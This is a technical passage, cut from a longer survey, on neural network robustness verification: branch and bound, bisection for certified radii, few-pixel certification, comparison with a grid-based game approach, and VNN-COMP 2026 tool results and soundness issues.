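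The method is exact because once it has split on every unstable ReLU, each case is linear. In practice, it can often stop much earlier, but the bound for each case has to take the splits into account. Linear programming can do this, and newer versions of CROWN do it faster on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN works this way and uses mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists it as the competition's winner.

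A verifier can also split the input region instead of the ReLUs. Cutting the square in half at x₁ = 0 leaves a and b between −r and 2r in the right half, where the line above each ReLU is (2/3) · (z + r). The bound on the margin there is 2 − 8r/3, which certifies a radius of 0.75 instead of 0.67. Further cuts bring the certified radius closer to 1, but splitting on the two ReLUs is enough to reach 1. When the input has hundreds of pixels, cutting the region into small enough pieces is usually infeasible.

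The order of the cases matters when an adversarial example exists, because the search can stop as soon as it finds one. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) prioritize cases that have already been split several times and have very negative bounds. In their introductory example, this finds an adversarial example after five cases instead of seven. Across 690 problems, they report speedups of up to 25 times on MNIST and 80 times on CIFAR-10, mainly where an adversarial example existed. Earlier work chose the order using Monte Carlo tree search over ReLU splits, whereas the tree search of Wu and colleagues explores changes to pixels.

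### From yes or no to a radius

Many verifiers only answer whether the network is safe within a given radius. This is enough to find the safe radius by bisection, since a network that is safe within 0.4 is also safe within 0.3. Suppose the radius is known to lie between 0 and 1, and its true value is 0.3:

| Query | Radius tested | Answer | The safe radius lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | not safe | 0 and 0.5 |
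| 2 | 0.25 | safe | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | not safe | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | not safe | 0.25 and 0.3125 |

Each query halves the interval, so ten queries reduce it to 1/1024 and twenty to about a millionth. A "not safe" answer can help even more, because it comes with an adversarial example. If the example from the first query is at distance 0.31, that distance is an upper bound on the safe radius, and the verifier can skip the third and fourth queries.

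Katz and colleagues used five fixed radii in this way. For one input to an aircraft network, Reluplex found an adversarial example within 0.05 and proved there was none within 0.025. Huang and colleagues call such definite answers Boolean guarantees. Bisection uses them to bring lower and upper bounds on the safe radius closer together, and the game's algorithms are meant to provide the same kind of bounds.

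An incomplete verifier can use bisection too, but an "unknown" result gives no upper bound on the safe radius. With linear bounds alone, the search on the small network would settle at 0.67, a valid lower bound that is smaller than the safe radius. An exact verifier that runs out of time has the same problem, so its result is an interval from the largest radius it has proved safe to the distance of the nearest adversarial example it has found.

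For a classifier with ten classes, the verifier has to show that the original class keeps a higher score than each of the other nine. If it checks only one of them, bisection gives the radius at which that class first matches the original class's score. This can be smaller than the targeted radius, since a third class may score higher than both.

### Feature robustness with frozen pixels

The same verifiers can compute feature robustness. For each feature, they fix all other pixels at their original values and find the radius by bisection or direct minimisation. The largest of these radii is the competitive value when Player I chooses a feature once.

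Suppose each input of the small network is a feature. With x₂ frozen at 0, a and b both equal x₁, so the margin is 2 − 2 · ReLU(x₁), which reaches zero at x₁ = 1. This feature's radius is therefore 1. With x₁ frozen at 0 instead, a is x₂ and b is −x₂, so one of the two ReLUs is always off. The margin is then 2 − |x₂|, which reaches zero at x₂ = 2 and x₂ = −2, giving a radius of 2. The competitive value is 2, and the cooperative value, with both inputs free, is 1.

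Freezing pixels also makes the bounds tighter. When only x₂ can change, a and b lie between −r and r, and the lines above the ReLUs are (x₂ + r)/2 and (−x₂ + r)/2. These lines add up to r, so the margin is at least 2 − r, and linear bounds certify the exact radius of 2 without any splits. Interval bounds still certify only 1, because they allow for both ReLUs equaling r at once.

For an image divided into ten features, ten bisection queries per feature make 100, but the verifier can skip most of them. Once it knows the radius of one feature, it can test the next feature at that radius. If it finds an adversarial example, the new feature cannot raise the maximum and needs no more queries. In the small network, starting with x₂ gives a radius of 2, and a single query for x₁ at that radius finds an adversarial example. Alpha-beta pruning saves work in the game in the same way, but each verifier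 query covers all real values of the free pixels, not just those on a grid.

### Proving robustness to few-pixel attacks

Verifiers for few-pixel attacks also freeze most of the image. To prove that no change to two pixels can fool a network, a verifier could check each pair of pixels in turn, letting both take any value and freezing the rest. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs, so this takes many queries but is still possible. The image has about 80 million groups of three, and *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (2025) describes checking every group as infeasible when groups have more than two pixels.

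A verifier can save queries by testing larger groups. Suppose an image has seven pixels. It has 21 pairs, but these seven groups of three contain all of them:

{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 7}, {3, 5, 6}.

If the network is safe when all three pixels of a group can change, it is also safe for the three pairs inside that group. Seven successful queries therefore replace 21. A query may fail because misclassification requires changing all three pixels or because the bound is loose, so the verifier then has to examine smaller groups.

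*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced CoVerD, which works on this principle. Larger groups mean fewer queries but more failures, so CoVerD predicts the group sizes in several possible collections and picks a collection before constructing it. It is sound and complete, and its queries are ordinary L∞ queries about the free pixels. The 2025 paper on convex hulls uses tighter bounds to make CoVerD 1.2 to 7.1 times faster. *FocusBranch* (2026) applies branch and bound to few-pixel robustness.

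Such proofs supply the lower bounds that DeepGame's L0 experiments lacked. If a verifier proves an image safe against all changes to two pixels and an attack succeeds by changing three, the L0 radius is exactly 3.

CoVerD's groups overlap, unlike the game's features. Every pair of pixels is in at least one group, so the proof also covers attacks that change pixels in two different features.

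## What the game and the other verifiers assume, prove and cost

Most of the differences in the table arise because the game tests individual grid images, while the other verifiers work from the network's weights.

| | Grid game | Incomplete verifier | Exact verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | queries for the upper bound, plus a Lipschitz constant for the lower bound | all weights | all weights |
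| Distances | any distance for the upper bound; L1, L2 and L∞ for the lower bound | L1, L2 and L∞ with CROWN | usually L∞; L1 and L2 with a suitable optimiser; L0 through many L∞ queries |
| Result if stopped early | the nearest adversarial example found, and a distance within which no grid image is adversarial | the largest radius proved safe so far | the largest radius proved safe so far, and the nearest adversarial example found |
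| Result if it finishes | the exact radius on the grid | a lower bound, often too small | the exact radius, to any chosen precision |
| Main driver of cost | number of input dimensions | size of the network | number of unstable ReLUs |

Wu and colleagues write that their results hold for any distance metric and can be adapted to measures of image similarity. Changing the distance is easy for the upper bound, because the search only has to measure how far its adversarial example is from the original. The same is true of any attack that only runs the network. A lower bound also requires a Lipschitz constant for the chosen distance.

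The difference in computation is largest for big images. One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, VNN-COMP, uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about it, which range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image. On a grid, an image of that size has up to 301,056 neighbours one step away and about 45 billion two steps away.

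Verifiers that work from the weights have a different weakness. Their speed depends on how the network is written, even if its outputs stay the same. Suppose the input z of a ReLU is always between 1 and 3. The ReLU is then stable and simply outputs z. The expression

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

gives the same output, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. A program called Relusplitter rewrites networks to make stable ReLUs unstable, and one of the competition's benchmarks mixes original and rewritten networks. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 queries in it, while Bright, a newer tool of the same type, solved 82. The game's values would not change at all, because they depend only on the network's outputs.

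### Can queries alone give a lower bound?

Wu and colleagues stress that their search for upper bounds is competitive with attacks that rely on white-box information, although their features need only grey-box or black-box access. Needing less access is an advantage when searching for upper bounds.

Queries alone cannot establish a lower bound, because another network could give the same outputs on every tested image and still misclassify an image in between. A Lipschitz constant rules out such a network, but queries cannot establish the constant either, since a steep dip may lie between two tested images. A valid constant therefore normally comes from the weights, and someone who has the weights can run α,β-CROWN instead.

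The game would keep its advantage in one arrangement, where the owner of a network keeps the weights secret but publishes a proven Lipschitz constant K, and an outside tester runs the game through queries. Even then, a single query proves a radius of margin / K, and on an image with hundreds of pixels the grid is too large for the game to improve on that. The tester also has to trust the owner's constant, and could just as well trust a radius that the owner computed with an exact verifier.

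SobolBox, one of the 2026 entries, relies on queries alone. It tests well-spread sample inputs, then uses optimisation to push the network's outputs towards their extremes. It returns "safe" if the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation. Its developer, Sarthak Das, describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound".

The organisers accepted 204 of SobolBox's "safe" answers, 203 of them for networks with at most five inputs. On a benchmark whose networks have 30 inputs, α,β-CROWN proved 418 queries safe and SobolBox proved none. SobolBox also found only 203 of the 662 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found there. The organisers recorded two incorrect results for SobolBox, both on image generators with only five inputs.

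### Bounds from both sides

Methods other than the game also provide anytime bounds like those of Wu and colleagues. Bisection with an exact verifier tightens an upper and a lower bound on the radius. An optimiser that minimises the distance directly also maintains both bounds as it runs. Its upper bound is the distance to the nearest adversarial example found so far, and its lower bound is the smallest distance that the unexplored cases could still allow.

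Bisection makes no progress when a query times out, because neither bound moves. If the safe radius is between 0.1 and 0.5 and the query at 0.3 times out, the next step is to try a smaller radius, such as 0.2. This often helps because a smaller region never has more unstable ReLUs and usually has fewer. Running an ordinary attack alongside the verifier can lower the upper bound.

The verifier's lower bound is also a stronger guarantee, because it covers every input within the proven radius, while the game's covers only grid images unless the margins at those images are large enough. Having both an upper and a lower bound is therefore no reason to prefer the game.

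### The field in 2026

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or valid counterexample, earns nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 for an incorrect result.

The 2026 edition lists 13 tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) listed seven a year earlier. DeepGame, the software for the game, is in neither list. Entry is voluntary, so its absence is not evidence of how well it performs. But the competition's problems cover all real-valued inputs in a region, and DeepGame could answer "safe" only with a valid Lipschitz constant and a fine enough grid.

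The table shows seven of the tools on the regular track, which has 3,373 queries.

| Tool | Method | Proved safe | Counterexamples | Total solved | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds on GPUs, branch and bound | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | several kinds of bounds, branch and bound on GPUs | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | set-based bounds, branch and bound | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
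| NeuralSAT | constraint solving with bounds | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| ACT | bounds, branch and bound, several search strategies | 799 | 759 | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | an attack, then linear bounds without splitting | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |
| SobolBox | sampling and optimisation, no weights | 204 (unsound) | 355 | 559 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN won both tracks and solved 94% of the regular one. As in 2025, the leading tools combine fast bounds on graphics processors with branch and bound. Vibecheck came second in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak made it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

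SuperSimple, which uses incomplete verification alone, proved 544 queries safe, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN. Part of this gap comes from the choice of queries. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that plain linear bounds could verify. On these two benchmarks, SuperSimple proved no queries and α,β-CROWN proved 266. On a malware benchmark without such a filter, SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 queries that α,β-CROWN proved.

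Progress since 2017 is easiest to see on the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues used to test Reluplex. Their runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query.

### Where exact verifiers run out of time

For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make networks easy to verify. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The distances are L∞, and "wide" networks have more units per layer.

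| Images and largest change | Network | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

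Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (5%) timed out, which can be enough to leave a comparison between networks unsettled. Depending on how those queries would turn out, the true share of robust images is between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide network in the second row, and between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard network above it. The wide network has the lower proven share but may be the more robust of the two. Its timeouts alone add up to almost 17 days of computing.

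Networks without such training are much harder to verify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares pairs of networks with the same seven-layer architecture. The first network in each pair learned to resist attacks by training on perturbed images. The second learned to imitate the first on perturbed images, with a penalty for loose interval bounds.

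On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, the first network classified 72.41% of the images correctly under a strong collection of attacks, but α,β-CROWN could not verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. For the second network, α,β-CROWN verified 65.08% of all test images, but the network classified only 79.21% of unchanged images correctly, compared with 88.67% for the first.

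Melis and colleagues got the same result, none out of ten, for the first network in all five of their settings. Ten images per network is a small sample, but the contrast is large. Both networks in a pair have the same architecture, so the difference comes from training, as it does in Tjeng and colleagues' comparison of two equally large networks.

### When an exact verifier is wrong

An exact verifier is exact only if its code is correct and its arithmetic matches the network's. Szász and colleagues built networks to mislead verifiers by exploiting mismatches in arithmetic, but errors also occur when no one is trying to cause them.

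The organisers of VNN-COMP recorded incorrect results for eight of the 13 tools in 2026. Agate, an early version of a new tool, had the most, with 955. A last-minute bug made it produce invalid counterexamples, and the organisers accepted none of them. A verifier is unsound if it answers "safe" for an unsafe region, which is a more dangerous error than an invalid counterexample. The published count combines the two kinds of error, so it does not show how serious NeuralSAT's 94 incorrect results are, or the 58 from another tool, nnenum.

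Rounding makes even counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier editions of the competition accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted region, so one tool could correctly prove a region safe while another received credit for a "counterexample" just beyond its edge. Since 2026, the input has had to lie within the region, with no tolerance. If the input meets this rule but the network's output misses its target by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use that counterexample to refute other tools' proofs.

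A false proof can also go unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), ACT answered "safe" to all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. This is surprising because ACT came tenth overall. It may have an unusually good method for these networks, or its bounds may be unsound. The competition results don't show which, because the benchmark's designers had removed every image on which a strong attack succeeded. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. ACT compares its bounds with sampled runs of the network, which catches some unsound bounds but not all.

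Tests with known answers avoid this problem. One competition benchmark turns 100 random 3-SAT puzzles, half of them solvable, into networks, much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100. SuperSimple gave 14 incorrect results. Rounding may have caused these errors, since a solution of the puzzle meets one of the conditions only with equality. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains hidden counterexamples that common attacks miss. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect result was on this benchmark.

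Troxell and colleagues take the opposite approach and build networks that are proven mathematically to be robust, so any counterexample a verifier reports must be wrong. Tests on these networks exposed several problems with numerical tolerances and a programming bug in popular verifiers.

One of their constructions uses pairs of ReLUs with the same input and different offsets. A simple case is

margin = 0.1 + ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s),

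with s between −2 and 2. The first ReLU is never smaller than the second, so the margin is always at least 0.1. Linear bounds replace each ReLU separately. The best line below the first is (s + 1)/2, and the line above the second is s/2 + 1, so the lower bound on the margin is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. Splitting on the second ReLU settles the matter: if it is off, the difference is at least 0, and if it is on, the difference is 1. With many such pairs, a verifier may have to split on most of them.

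The game has an advantage over the other verifiers here because it runs the actual program, so its results for grid images already include any rounding. Extending those results to all other inputs again relies on an idealised network. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal for exact verifiers, which is to output a proof with each "safe" answer so that a separate program can check it.

### Tree search inside branch and bound

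Some current verifiers use Monte Carlo tree search to explore ReLU splits rather than changes to pixels. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025), by Kota Fukuda and colleagues, introduced ABONN, which uses tree search to choose which case a branch-and-bound verifier examines next. ACT's developers write that its search draws on several earlier methods, including one from that paper.

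Ordinary branch and bound takes cases in the order they arise, whereas ABONN rates each case by how likely it is to contain a counterexample. The later method of Zhang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ABONN, uses the same idea. It favours heavily split cases because they leave less room for a false alarm.

A verifier that always opened the branch with the highest rating could stay in the wrong part of the tree, so tree search adds a bonus for branches it has rarely visited. In the game, Wu and colleagues use the bonus √(2 ln N / m), where m is the number of visits to the branch and N is the total for all branches at that point. Suppose there are two branches, one with a rating of 0.6 after eight visits and the other with a rating of 0.4 after one visit. Their scores are 0.6 + 0.74 = 1.34 and 0.4 + 2.10 = 2.50, so the verifier opens the second branch next.

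Tree search suits this task better than it suits changing pixels. Each split creates only two cases, far fewer than the moves available on an image. A bound applies to every input in a case, whereas a random playout tests only a handful of images. Once the verifier has closed every case, it has a proof. This approach keeps the game's search method but has no second player.

Fukuda and colleagues tested ABONN on 552 verification problems against leading verifiers. Any gain has to come mainly from problems that have a counterexample, because when a network is robust the verifier must rule out a counterexample in every case. Zhang and colleagues add that a fixed search rule may miss counterexamples. Their method, Oliva, has a variant that makes random choices, so repeated runs explore the tree differently. Its speedups include some on problems where the earlier tree search did poorly.

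The competition results suggest that a better order would settle few additional queries. On the regular track, α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples, and SuperSimple found 1,007 with an attack alone, before any splitting. The order of the cases could have mattered only for the difference of 175, about 5% of the track. ACT found 759, but it entered fewer benchmarks and combines several search methods, so its count is weak evidence about tree search in particular.
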